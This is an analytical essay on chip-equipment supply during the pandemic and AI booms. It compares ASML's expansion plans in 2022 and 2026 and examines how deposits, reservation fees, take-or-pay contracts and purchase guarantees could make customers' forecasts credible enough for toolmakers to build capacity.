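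Requests for earlier delivery are a little more informative than forecasts, because a chipmaker that takes a machine early usually has to pay for it early and find cleanroom space for it. Dickerson reported "constant requests from customers to accelerate our ramp and deliver earlier" in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMAT CEO Says Chip Demand Robust, Adds 'Multiyear' Fab Investments Are Needed* (2026). But a customer that expects a long wait may ask for an early date just to improve its place in the queue, and the request costs nothing until the toolmaker agrees to it.

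Some customers now also risk money on their orders. Applied Materials' finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that purchase orders were arriving further ahead of delivery and that contracts now included fees for cancelling or speeding up an order, according to Toyo Keizai's *米アプライド･マテリアルズの最新決算が映す｢AI半導体の供給逼迫｣ 顧客は2年先まで発注を確約* (2026). Cohen and colleagues had recommended a cancellation fee, arguing that it would make soft orders more believable by making false ones expensive. The effect of the new fees depends on their size and on whether they apply to the whole eight-quarter forecast or only to signed orders.

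Chipmakers could also make forecasts more useful by stating how unsure they are. After the field studies, the chipmaker began giving toolmakers a range of possible orders instead of one number. A forecast of 5 to 10 machines lets a toolmaker prepare for the first five and place orders for the other machines' parts that it could cancel cheaply. A forecast of eight machines that later becomes five looks like a broken promise, even if the chipmaker knew from the start that five was possible. A chipmaker that wants to secure more capacity still has an incentive to exaggerate, and can do so by raising both ends of the range.

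Applied Materials gave no figures in August for how often its largest customers had changed or dropped earlier forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the new ones are. Still, the company cited customers' longer-term demand signals when it said it was hiring and training enough people to double its quarterly output of systems by 2028. In December, Arcuri asked Dickerson whether customers would need all that capacity, which Arcuri estimated could support a market for wafer fab equipment of $320 billion a year. UBS had forecast in June that the market would reach $250 billion by 2028. Dickerson declined to adopt $320 billion as the company's forecast but counted it among the possibilities Applied Materials has weighed, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Sees No AI Spending Slowdown* (2026).

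## What toolmakers did in the surges of 2021 and 2026

Applied Materials is hiring for demand that nobody can confirm until 2028. ASML made a similar decision during the pandemic boom, and the results are now visible. When orders surged in 2021 and 2022, it announced a large expansion, and then demand paused. In 2026 its customers again want more machines than it can build. ASML is the easiest toolmaker to compare across the two surges because it publishes how many machines it plans to make and how many it sells.

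Besides EUV systems, ASML makes older types that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion systems, project the pattern through a thin layer of water. The others are called dry systems.

| | Pandemic boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | ASML could meet about half of demand at the peak | Customers raised their forecasts throughout 2026 |
| Decision | November 2022: capacity for 90 EUV and 600 DUV systems a year by 2025–2026 | July 2026: 30% more EUV and immersion systems in 2027, and possibly another 30% in 2028 |
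| Output | 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems sold in 2025 | About 65 low-NA EUV and 130 immersion systems expected in 2026 |
| Outcome | Orders fell short in 2024, and ASML did not need the full capacity | ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 |

### The plan of 2022 and the pause that followed

In September 2021 ASML forecast sales of €24 billion to €30 billion for 2025, which soon looked too low. At the peak of the boom, the company could meet only about half of the demand for its machines (van Gerven 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). ASML looked for ways to build more in response to new information about the market (Bits&Chips, *ASML hints at 60 billion euros in sales by 2030*).

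In November 2022 ASML (2022) raised its 2025 revenue forecast to €30–40 billion. It planned capacity for 90 EUV and 600 DUV systems a year by 2025–2026, and 20 high-NA systems a year by 2027–2028. AllMind's *Q4 2022 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* gives its capacity at the time as 375 DUV systems a year and about 50 EUV systems in 2022, rising to 60 in 2023.

The plan would have raised EUV capacity by 80% and DUV capacity by 60% from 2022 levels, or by between 12% and 22% a year. If customers at the peak wanted twice what ASML could build, they wanted about 100 EUV and 750 DUV systems a year. The finished plan would have met 90% of that EUV demand and 80% of the DUV demand. These figures are rough, because the estimate that demand was twice capacity covers all types of machine and probably includes some inflated orders. Still, ASML seems to have planned for somewhat less than peak demand even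 while customers were queuing.

ASML wrote in the same announcement that it was "preparing for cyclicality". According to van Gerven, the company could activate the extra capacity when needed. It had already begun the slow parts of expanding. In the 12 months before the earnings call it hired close to 10,000 people, about a quarter of its workforce, and it was investing in factories in the Netherlands, Berlin, Taiwan and South Korea.

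The next table compares the plan with the number of machines that ASML's annual reports count as sold each year.

| Year | EUV systems | DUV systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 227 | 258 |
| 2021 | 42 | 267 | 309 |
| 2022 | 40 | 305 | 345 |
| 2023 | 53 | 396 | 449 |
| 2024 | 44 | 374 | 418 |
| 2025 | 48 | 279 | 327 |
| Planned capacity, 2025–2026 | 90 | 600 | 690 |

These counts include some used machines. They also lag behind output when ASML uses fast shipments, because it records those sales only after the customer accepts the machine. ASML used fast shipments often in 2022, so it recorded sales of 40 EUV systems that year although it could build about 50.

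In 2023 ASML sold nearly as much as it could build, partly because Chinese chipmakers bought so many older machines. Orders then weakened, and in the third quarter of 2024 they came to €2.6 billion, compared with sales of €7.5 billion. ASML (2024) cut the top of its 2025 sales forecast from €40 billion to €35 billion. In July 2025 it told investors that it could not confirm growth in 2026 because of economic and political uncertainty. Orders had recovered to €5.4 billion by the third quarter of 2025, but ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect sales to fall in 2026.

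In 2025, ASML sold 53% of the EUV machines and 47% of the DUV machines that its planned capacity would have allowed. If it had finished the whole expansion by then, about half of that capacity would have stood idle. The 279 DUV machines it sold would have filled only three quarters of the capacity it already had in 2022. Holding back part of the expansion saved ASML a good deal of money in those years.

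ASML's revenue, however, was €32.7 billion in 2025, within the range it had forecast in 2022. Newer machines cost more and service income had grown, so ASML reached that range with about half the machines it had forecast. The revenue forecast was therefore a poor guide to capacity, because the need for cleanrooms and assembly staff depends on the number of machines.

In January 2026 ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts, nearly 4% of its workforce. On the same day ASML (2026) forecast sales of at least €34 billion for the year, up from €32.7 billion. The cuts fell mainly on managers in its technology and IT departments, so they are little indication of how many machines it could assemble. A few weeks later, customers began asking for much more than the modest growth ASML had planned for.

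### ASML's statements in 2026

ASML raised its sales forecast for 2026 three times during the year, and its plans for low-NA EUV systems rose with it.

| 2026 | Sales forecast for 2026 | Low-NA systems in 2026 | Low-NA systems in 2027 | Low-NA systems in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | At least €34 billion | – | – | – |
| April | €36–40 billion | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July | €43–45 billion | About 65 | About 85 | About 110, under study |
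| October | €44–45 billion | – | About 85, too few for demand | About 110 and perhaps a dozen more, still too few |

In April 2026, Dassen said ASML could build at least 80 low-NA systems in 2027 if customer demand supported it (ASML, 2026). A week later, Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", as van Gerven reported.

During 2025, ASML expected significantly lower demand for immersion systems the following year, so it began 2026 with slow production. Demand then picked up, and ASML and its suppliers had to speed up again. In July, ASML was pleased that it could ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025. Because it had prepared for a weaker market, output of its main DUV product stayed flat in a year when the company's sales grew by more than a third.

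By July the evidence of demand was stronger. ASML (2026) explained that chipmakers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which let them see further ahead in their market and made them more willing to commit. ASML expected its sales to makers of advanced logic chips to grow by about 25% in 2026 and its sales to memory makers by 75%. It had received nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028, and it planned to raise its immersion capacity by the same percentages as its EUV capacity.

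An analyst asked on the July call whether ASML was waiting for purchase orders before adding capacity. Dassen replied, "we're not waiting, we're preempting", according to Benzinga. He pointed out that ASML did not yet have orders for all the low-NA systems it was considering for 2028. This is some evidence against the idea that toolmakers act only on signed orders, but ASML was still investigating and preparing for the 2028 increase and had not committed to it. Dassen also described the 85 systems for 2027 as a balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML had asked of its suppliers, so the plan left little room for demand to grow further.

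Demand grew further. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported in October that customers kept raising their forecasts for the next few years, mainly because they expected AI investment to be larger and last longer. Six months after his promise to shareholders, Fouquet said that the planned supply would fall short in both 2027 and 2028. "ASML itself is now the bottleneck," Han Dieperink of the wealth manager Aureus, which holds ASML shares, told Khaleej Times.

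ASML has not said how large the shortfall will be. It is considering adding a dozen machines to the 110 planned for 2028, an increase of about 11%. That is how many it thinks it might manage to add, and customers may want many more. The increase is far smaller than the gap at the peak of the pandemic boom, when ASML could meet only half of demand.

ASML has still raised its deliveries quickly. It sold 91 lithography systems in the second quarter of 2026 and 121 in the third, including used ones, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktienanalyse* (2026). Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported that it forecast fourth-quarter sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion. The middle of that range is 67% above its first-quarter sales. Some of the rise in sales comes from more expensive machines and from upgrades, many of which ASML can install as software with little interruption to the customer's production.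 The fourth quarter is also usually its strongest.

A shortage also has some benefits for ASML. Dassen said in July that strong demand gave the company more freedom to raise prices, although customers had ordered so far ahead that the effect would take time. ASML expects higher prices to help its results in 2027 and 2028. Raising prices by 11% on 110 machines would bring in as much extra revenue as selling a dozen more machines, with no additional parts or staff. The shortage therefore hurts ASML less financially than it hurts its customers. This does not mean ASML is prolonging it, since the company could raise prices and add capacity at the same time.

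### Whether the expansion of 2022 explains the speed

ASML plans to increase low-NA systems from about 65 in 2026 to about 110 in 2028, or 69% in two years, without any new cleanrooms. In 2022 it allowed three to four years for an 80% increase. The current plan is probably faster because ASML had already built much of the capacity it now needs.

Staff numbers support this. ASML's workforce grew only slightly between April and October 2026, but the company had hired nearly 10,000 people in one year during the previous boom, and many of them now have several years of experience.

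ASML's floor space also fits this explanation. If the company laid out its halls for 90 EUV systems a year, as it planned in 2022, it would have to cut the time each machine spends there by 18% to build 110 in the same space, and by 26% to build 122. ASML says it has been shortening assembly times. If it had laid out the halls for only 65 systems, reaching 110 would require a 41% cut, which is much harder to believe.

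The growth in 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from using idle capacity. At the start of 2023, ASML expected to be able to build 60 EUV systems that year. It sold 48 in 2025 and is targeting 65 in 2026, so it could have managed most of the rise without much of the later expansion. The first test of the expansion will come in 2027, when ASML's output is due to go well beyond its 2023 capacity.

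If ASML's full capacity for 90 low-NA systems had been ready in 2026, it could in principle have shipped 25 more than it did. It's not clear that customers would have taken them, because many chipmakers were still waiting for their own cleanrooms. But ASML does not expect to pass 90 until 2028, two years later than it originally planned. Evidently it needed parts and trained assembly teams as well as halls. Immersion systems had a similar problem on a smaller scale. ASML had the space and knowledge to build them at the 2025 rate, when it sold about 130, but after slowing production it needed several months to return to that pace.

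ASML's expansion during the pandemic boom may therefore have helped the company in 2026, even though it looked excessive in 2024 and 2025. A toolmaker that judged the 2022 expansion by its results at the end of 2025 would have called it a mistake, but two years later the same buildings and staff may earn back their cost several times over.

Two surges at one company are too little evidence to show why toolmakers are cautious. The surges are not independent, because ASML began the second with staff and buildings from the first. Both expansion plans are also known only from ASML's own statements to investors, and outsiders can count the machines it sells but not how many it could have built. Between 2023 and 2025, ASML held back part of its expansion when orders fell. All three explanations predict this, since a company would do the same if it remembered past crashes, doubted its customers'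 forecasts, or worried about paying for idle halls.

The immersion episode helps a little to separate the possible causes of toolmakers' slow response. ASML slowed production because it expected lower demand in 2026, but demand turned out higher. A company with plenty of money and no fear of crashes would have made the same forecasting error. This suggests that the quality of the information toolmakers receive is one cause, though the evidence covers only one product in one year.

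The two cases count against the stronger claim that toolmakers never build ahead of orders. ASML announced the 2022 expansion after a severe shortage, when its customers' demand was plain, but it was also preparing for later years in which it had few firm orders. In July 2026 it was preparing for 110 machines without orders for all of them. Both times, a shortage or a very strong order book came first.

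### The other four toolmakers

Applied Materials has the most ambitious plan, which is to double its quarterly output by 2028, while ASML plans to raise its yearly low-NA output by 69% between 2026 and 2028. The difference fits the newsvendor rule, under which a toolmaker with rivals should plan for higher demand than a sole supplier. It may also arise because etching and deposition tools are much smaller and simpler than EUV systems, and because Applied Materials can usually find more than one supplier for its parts.

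Other toolmakers have expanded on a timeline similar to ASML's in the pandemic boom. Lam Research opened its largest factory, in Malaysia, in August 2021, and KLA enlarged its factory in Singapore in 2022. Both companies had the new space during the slower years that followed. Tokyo Electron began work in 2025 on a new production building for its etching machines in Miyagi, in northern Japan, which it expects to finish in 2027. It committed to the building before the surge of 2026, in a year when ASML was unwilling to promise any growth.

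This is weak evidence for a general rule, since a new factory's floor area does not show how many machines a company can ship. But it suggests that companies with direct competitors are at least as willing as ASML to put up buildings early, and that toolmakers can respond faster in 2026 partly because several did so in 2021 and 2022.

### Caution among chipmakers

Toolmakers see demand for AI only through the orders and forecasts of chipmakers, who have been cautious too. Spending on AI infrastructure rose from $225 billion in 2024 to $423 billion in 2025, and the bank UBS expected it to reach $572 billion in 2026. But *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that chipmakers were raising their own investment only modestly, and attributes their restraint to past booms and busts. Nvidia had $500 billion in orders, and its chief executive, Jensen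 Huang, went to a TSMC sports event to persuade TSMC's chief executive to supply more wafers.

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said he was very nervous about whether the demand for AI was real, and that investing so much without care would be a disaster for TSMC. The company still planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. By October it planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion, roughly 50% more than in 2025. The company had raised its budget in steps, and AI spending was well ahead of it.

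TSMC's own customers wanted it to expand faster. In the spring of 2026 an executive at the chip designer Broadcom called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck, van Gerven reported. SK Hynix and Micron expected the shortage of memory chips to last until 2028 or even 2030. Elon Musk complained that Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others had a maximum rate at which they were comfortable expanding, and added, "That rate is much less than we would like." He said this while presenting Terafab, a chip factory he plans to build himself. Intel has since joined the project.

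Musk's complaint is a credible description of chipmakers, but he is not a neutral judge of how fast they should grow. If TSMC builds too much, it pays for the empty factories, while buyers of computing get cheaper chips. He would carry that risk himself with Terafab, which had not produced a chip by October. Toolmakers would also find his orders hard to judge, because a new chipmaker has no record of forecasts to check.

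Huang publicly encouraged TSMC to double its most advanced capacity over the next decade, which works out to only about 7% a year. ASML plans to increase its output of EUV machines by 30% in one year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first is growth in TSMC's total capacity and the second is growth in the capacity that all chipmakers add each year. Still, even the most prominent buyer of AI chips was not publicly asking for anything close to a doubling every year.

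TSMC said in July that it did not expect the supply of equipment to limit its expansion. ASML, which sells TSMC its most important machines, said in October that it would fall short of demand for two years. Both statements could be true. TSMC is ASML's top customer and may expect to be served first. Memory makers may then be the ones who wait, since they are expanding faster, as ASML's forecasts of 75% growth in memory sales and 25% in advanced logic suggest. Alternatively, TSMC's plans may be modest enough that ASML can supply all the machines it needs.

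Any judgment of ASML has to account for caution among chipmakers. If chipmakers order fewer machines than AI developers would like, the developers are left short even when a toolmaker fills every order. In 2026, caution by both chipmakers and ASML seems to have played a part. Chipmakers were slow to raise their budgets in 2025, and ASML correctly read that as weak demand and prepared for it. When budgets rose in 2026, ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 were already too small.

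### The fall in chip shares in November 2026

By mid-October ASML's shares had risen by nearly 70% in 2026. They fell by 11.5% over the month as a whole, despite strong results, amid a sell-off in AI and chip shares before the American midterm elections, according to finanzen.at's *Why ASML Holdings Fell in October* (2026). Some investors doubted that AI spending would earn a return, and others worried that higher interest rates would make data centres harder to finance. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that the main cause was scepticism about the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029.

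ASML's shares fell most sharply in the third week of November, from €1,355.60 at the close on Friday 13 November to about €1,160 a week later, a loss of some 14%. They fell by 9.3% on the last day alone, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026). That day's low of €1,155 was a third below the highest price of the previous 12 months. The shares rose by 8.9% the following Monday and fell by 5.6% on Tuesday, AktienCheck's *ASML-Aktie EuroStoxx50 Verlierer des Tages* (2026) reported.

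ASML had released no bad news. AktienCheck cites a Reuters report that investors were selling AI shares after Anthropic's stock market listing failed to restore confidence in the sector. They were also worried about high share prices, heavy spending by AI companies and tighter American export rules. Since 18 November, according to press reports, the United States has required licences for sales of certain AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries. Export rules affect ASML more directly in China, where it expects to make about 20% of its 2026 sales.

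No toolmaker appears to have reduced its expansion plans because of the sell-off. ASML kept buying back its shares, and *ASML-Aktie* (Schröder, 2026) reported on 2 December that demand was still strong. Applied Materials was still reporting requests for earlier delivery in November, and in December it still planned to double its output. Neither company had much reason to change its plans within a few weeks. ASML already had orders for nearly all the EUV systems it plans to ship in 2027, and the customers had begun building the factories where the systems will go.

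A falling share price can still reduce toolmakers' orders. If investors stop financing AI companies on easy terms, cloud companies may cut their spending, and chipmakers would then order fewer machines, with a delay of some months at each step. The machines at risk would be those for 2028 and later, the same period for which ASML is weighing its next increase. ASML has to decide whether to prepare for a dozen more machines while investors are asking whether customers will want the first 110.

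Weak orders brought ASML's share price down in October 2024. In November 2026 investors worried that orders would weaken, though there was no visible sign yet that they had. ASML stopped publishing its quarterly orders at the start of 2026, so outsiders now know less about them. It will probably next say how many orders it holds, and whether it has changed its plans for 2028, when it reports its full-year results, due on 26 January 2027.

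## Which commitments would lead toolmakers to build

Before ASML prepares a dozen more machines for 2028, it needs some assurance that customers will still want them then. Besides giving a forecast, customers can agree to bear part of the loss if demand collapses. The table ranks eight kinds of commitment by how much of that loss they shift from the toolmaker to the customer.

| Commitment | Who bears the loss in a bust | What it tells the toolmaker | How it fails |
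|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forecast | Toolmaker | What the customer says it will want | The customer changes it at no cost |
| Long-term agreement | Mostly the toolmaker | The customer expects to keep buying for years | Both sides renegotiate when the market turns |
| Price premium on delivery | Toolmaker | How urgently the customer wants a machine | It buys a place in the queue and ends with the boom |
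| Forfeitable deposit | Customer up to the deposit, then the toolmaker | The customer expects to take the machine | The deposit doesn't cover parts and buildings |
| Capacity reservation fee | Customer up to the fee, then the toolmaker | How many production slots the customer expects to use | The toolmaker keeps the fee and builds too little |
| Take-or-pay contract | Customer, if it can pay | The customer accepts nearly all the risk | The customer goes bankrupt or fights the contract in court |
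| Customer money for the factory | Customer, for buildings and equipment | The customer wants capacity itself | Staff and suppliers remain unfunded |
| State guarantee to buy | Taxpayers | A government wants the capacity whatever the market does | Governments change their minds, or pay for capacity that doesn't work |

Contracts often combine several of these commitments. Their terms can change the ranking, since a 60% deposit protects a toolmaker better than a 5% reservation fee.

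### Offers that leave the toolmaker exposed

TSMC's plans for high-NA EUV show how little a toolmaker can rely on a customer's plan. In April 2026 TSMC put off large-scale use of the machines until about 2029 because they were too expensive for mass production, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026). The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reported that by September the company had committed to using them from 2030. If ASML had built a hall for an earlier start, the hall would have stood partly empty, and the change of plan alone would not have obliged TSMC to pay for it.

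Long-term agreements are more substantial, but most of those ASML cites are between chipmakers and their customers. If a cloud company promises to buy memory chips for five years, the chipmaker gains some protection and may order more tools. But it does not have to pass that protection on to toolmakers. In a slump, it could cancel its tool orders and fill the agreement using machines it already owns.

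Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that people working for Elon Musk's Terafab project, which belongs to Tesla and SpaceX, had asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times. World Journal's *馬斯克傳準備高價「光速」搶購半導體設備 啟動Terafab晶圓廠大計* relays Bloomberg's account that Musk would pay far more than the quoted prices if suppliers served Terafab first. The venture had placed no firm orders because it had not settled which technology to use or where to make the chips.

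The Terafab team gave suppliers little information about the products it would make, and once asked on a Friday holiday for a quotation by Monday, according to Banker's *Мъск се цели в революция при чиповете с проекта Terafab* (2026). Samsung, which the team also approached, instead offered Tesla more capacity at its planned factory in Texas.

Terafab's first step is a pilot line for 3,000 wafers a month. By Kandek's ratios, a year's output would supply about two thirds of the 3-nanometre wafers for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and none of the memory. The project's goal is a terawatt of computing capacity a year, or 1,000 gigawatts, which would require about 3,500 EUV systems. ASML would need 32 years to build that many at its planned 2028 rate. The pilot line needs few machines, and no toolmaker could sensibly plan for the full goal.

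ASML was still "kicking the tyres" on the size of the Terafab opportunity in October, Dassen told reporters (The Korea Times, *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out*, 2026). That month Musk claimed that ASML and other suppliers would speed up their shipments, and gave late 2028 as the target for volume production (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*). If toolmakers speed up those shipments without adding capacity, another chipmaker will wait longer.

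A premium can pay for new capacity if the customer pays it early enough. Suppose a customer paid 50% extra on 20 low-NA systems at €180 million each. The extra €1.8 billion would exceed ASML's capital spending in 2025. If the customer paid it on delivery, ASML would receive it only if the boom lasted, and in the earlier plant example the payoff in a boom had to triple before building early became the better choice. A nonrefundable payment in advance would protect ASML in a bust too.

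### How money at risk makes a forecast believable

A chipmaker that doubts its own forecast is less likely to put down a deposit it could lose. Suppose an assured delivery date is worth €20 million to a chipmaker if it turns out to need the machine. One chipmaker is 90% sure that it will, and another puts the chance at 30%. If reserving is free, both reserve. If the toolmaker requires a €10 million deposit, forfeited on cancellation, the confident chipmaker expects to gain €18 million from the date and lose €1 million on the deposit, so it still reserves. The doubtful one expects to gain €6 million and lose €7 million, so it doesn't.

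*Contracting to Assure Supply* (Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, 2001) analyses this problem for a manufacturer that knows more about demand than its only supplier of a critical part. The manufacturer offers a forecast and a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer then learns more about demand and places its final order. The contract can include firm commitments, which the manufacturer must pay for whatever its final order, and options to buy more. A manufacturer that expects high demand can prove it by offering terms that would be too expensive for one that expects low demand.

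Cachon and Lariviere also distinguished between suppliers that must build the capacity a contract calls for and suppliers that can quietly build less. Toolmakers are closer to the second group. A chipmaker can count the machines it receives, but it cannot easily tell whether ASML has prepared a test bay for 2029. A fee that the toolmaker keeps whether or not it builds gives it no reason to build. The customer needs the right to a refund for late delivery, or an auditor who can inspect the bays and staff.

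In *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information*, Özalp Özer and Wei Wei (2006) compared two ways for a supplier to get an honest forecast from a manufacturer. The supplier can offer a menu of capacity reservations at different fees, so that the manufacturer's choice reveals its forecast, or the manufacturer can place part of its order before the supplier builds anything. Which works better depends on how much more the manufacturer knows and on the profit at stake. They also found that an advance order, combined with a payment for unused capacity, could lead to the amount of capacity that is best for the two companies jointly.

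Murat Erkoc and David Wu (2005), in *Managing High-Tech Capacity Expansion via Reservation Contracts*, studied a reservation fee that the customer can deduct from the purchase price. A chipmaker that reserves ten slots at €18 million each pays €180 million at the start. If it later buys only seven machines, priced at €180 million each, it pays €162 million for each on delivery and forfeits €54 million on the three unused slots. If it uses every slot, the fee costs it nothing extra. Erkoc and Wu found that such contracts become less attractive to the supplier as the customer's profit margin shrinks. Toolmakers are therefore likely to get better terms during a chip shortage than after it.

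None of these contracts helps customers foresee a crash. A small deposit is enough to screen out customers that doubt their own forecasts, but a toolmaker needs a much larger one to protect itself when all its customers make the same honest mistake.

ASML's accounts give a rough estimate of how much larger a deposit must be to cover the toolmaker's loss. In 2025 the company had €7.9 billion of buildings and equipment and sold €24.5 billion of new machines, or about 32 cents of plant per euro of yearly machine sales. At that ratio, the capacity to build one €180 million system a year requires about €58 million of plant. The machine costs about €85 million to make, so a customer that cancels halfway through could also leave ASML with €42 million of half-built machine. If neither the plant nor the unfinished machine had any other use, ASML would need a deposit of about €100 million, or 56% of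 the price, to cover its loss. In the example above, €10 million, less than 6% of the price, was enough to deter the doubtful chipmaker.

### ASML's deposits and the orders it turns away

In October 2026 ASML was demanding sizeable down payments, which Dassen described as "enough to hurt" a customer that later tried to cancel. By that description, they resemble the smaller of the two deposits, since they are meant to influence the customer's behaviour.

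Some customers asked to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML was holding off while it assessed whether those customers would be ready and how much it could build, Khaleej Times reported. Dassen told analysts that ASML was also waiting because he did not want to accept distant orders from three customers and then have to tell a fourth, "sorry, we're sold out".

If ASML sold all its 2030 output to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, Micron could not buy the machines it needed for its next factories at any price, because it has no other supplier. Accepting early orders would also favour the companies that were richest or most optimistic in 2026. Micron might have a better use for the machines in 2030 but not know it yet. A toolmaker with competitors has less reason to refuse early orders, because customers it cannot supply can buy elsewhere.

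Dassen's concern makes sense only if ASML expects its output in 2029 and 2030 to be limited. If it could expand to fill every order, accepting three customers' orders would not harm the fourth. ASML may doubt that it can build enough by then, however many orders it has, or it may not want to commit to a larger expansion until it knows more.

Prices may matter too, although ASML has not given them as a reason. ASML agrees prices long before delivery, so accepting orders for 2030 now could fix prices for machines whose value to customers is still rising. ASML could avoid that by leaving the price open, but the order would then be less definite.

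The refusal weakens the idea that toolmakers are waiting only for customers to commit. ASML had customers willing to order three or four years ahead, and it turned them down for the time being. It evidently did not need signed orders to start a building, because it had broken ground in September on the Eindhoven site, whose first phase should open in 2029, without accepting orders for that year.

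Customers could avoid Dassen's problem by guaranteeing payment for idle capacity instead of ordering machines early. An order for 2030 reserves a particular machine, so it takes a slot from someone else. Under the guarantee, customers would pay ASML for each slot above an agreed number that stood empty in 2030, and would get no priority for those slots if demand held up. Micron could then buy one of them even if TSMC had given the guarantee. But TSMC has little reason to pay for capacity that its competitors can use.

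### How such commitments have worked before

In 2012, three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research over five years. They also bought about 23% of its shares for some €3.9 billion, which ASML passed on to its existing shareholders. The research money helped to develop EUV, as well as machines for larger wafers, a project the industry later shelved. It did not pay for factory space. The programme shows that rival chipmakers can fund the same toolmaker when all of them need the result, but it did not test whether they would pay for capacity that might stand idle.

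Governments paid for vaccine manufacturing capacity in advance in 2020. The United States funded several developers of COVID-19 vaccines and paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked. It gave Pfizer a purchase guarantee instead, agreeing in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer built its production with its own money and began shipping in December. It still had to halve its 2020 target, from 100 million doses worldwide to 50 million, partly because raw-material suppliers could not expand fast enough.

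In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), the economists Castillo, Ahuja, Susan Athey, Michael Kremer and colleagues argued for paying for vaccine capacity as well as doses. They pointed out that a company can fill an order late from the capacity it already has, so a country that orders doses may only be buying a place in the queue. They estimated that enough capacity for three billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 a course. Vaccine makers charged a tiny fraction of that, so they had far too little reason to build capacity on their own.

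A customer that pays to reserve capacity may not get the output it needs. In June 2020 the American government signed a $628 million agreement that reserved production at the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions. Workers at its Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of vaccine in 2021, regulators stopped production, and the government ended the agreement that November. Congressional investigators later found that quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. A customer that reserves slots at a toolmaker should hold back part of the fee until the new line has delivered working machines.

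The American government backed several vaccines because it expected some to fail, and one failure did not make the others less useful. A collapse in AI spending, however, would leave chip tools of every kind unsold at once. Governments are not always reliable buyers either. When the need for vaccines faded, some European countries stopped taking doses ordered through the European Union, and Pfizer sued Poland and Hungary in 2023.

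Solar panel makers signed some of the strongest private commitments in the 2000s, when they were short of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. Spot prices passed $400 a kilogram in 2008. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American producer, sold polysilicon under long-term take-or-pay contracts at fixed prices, with part of the price paid in advance. After signing such contracts, it began building a plant in Tennessee that cost about $1.2 billion.

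By 2012 the spot price had fallen below $20, as new Chinese producers oversupplied the market. A subsidiary of the German panel maker SolarWorld stopped taking the agreed quantities, and Hemlock sued. The subsidiary argued that Chinese subsidies had caused the collapse and that the contract's damages were an unlawful penalty. An American appeals court rejected both arguments in 2017 and upheld a judgment of about $793 million. SolarWorld had filed for insolvency three months earlier, so Hemlock had little prospect of collecting most of the money. Hemlock had already closed its Tennessee plant, which never began commercial production.

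Take-or-pay contracts therefore helped persuade a supplier to build, which is what a shortage of machines would require. They failed later, when the buyer owed the most and was least able to pay. A contract with a young AI company could fail in the same way, because a collapse in AI spending would leave the toolmaker's halls idle and ruin the company that had promised to pay for them. Hemlock did at least keep the money it had collected in advance.

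### The size of a guarantee for 100 extra EUV systems

ASML plans to build about 110 low-NA systems in 2028. A customer that feared a takeoff-scale surge might want capacity for another 100 a year, and would need to know what that would cost if nobody bought them. The estimate below assumes that:

- each system sells for €180 million and costs €85 million to make, so 100 cost €8.5 billion a year;
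- ASML needs €6 billion of new buildings and equipment, in proportion to what it has now, and its suppliers need as much again;
- ASML needs 10,000 more people at €100,000 a year each;
- suppliers receive the remaining €6.9 billion of production costs, and could not quickly cut 40% of their own costs;
- buildings and equipment last ten years and have no other use.

| € billion | ASML | Suppliers | Both |
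|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Their cost per year | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Idle staff per year | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Total for one idle year | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Total for two idle years, followed by closure | 8.0 | 10.4 | 18.4 |

An idle year would cost €4.4 billion (about $4.9 billion), less than 1% of the $572 billion that UBS expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Two idle years followed by closure would cost about $20 billion, or 3.6% of that spending. The guarantee might not have to cover the whole loss. In the earlier plant example, a guarantee of 33 was enough to make a toolmaker build at once, although it stood to lose 50 in a bust. The same proportion of the loss here would be about €12 billion.

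These figures could easily be wrong by half in either direction. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) gives ASML's EUV sales for the third quarter of 2026 as €4.1 billion from 17 systems, or about €240 million each. Some may have been high-NA systems, which cost about twice as much. If the low-NA price were that high and costs rose in proportion, the idle year would cost about €5.9 billion. The estimate also leaves out half-finished machines, which could add several billion euros if a bust came suddenly. The cost would be lower if ASML could use some of the space for other products or to replace older halls, or if suppliers found other customers.

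If the surge came, 100 extra EUV systems would support about 29 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, at 3.5 systems per gigawatt. At $10 billion per gigawatt, those chips would rent for about $290 billion a year, almost 60 times the cost of the idle capacity. Much of that rent would go on electricity, buildings and the chips themselves. Even so, the guarantee would look cheap to buyers of AI computing if they put the chance of needing the extra machines at just a few percent.

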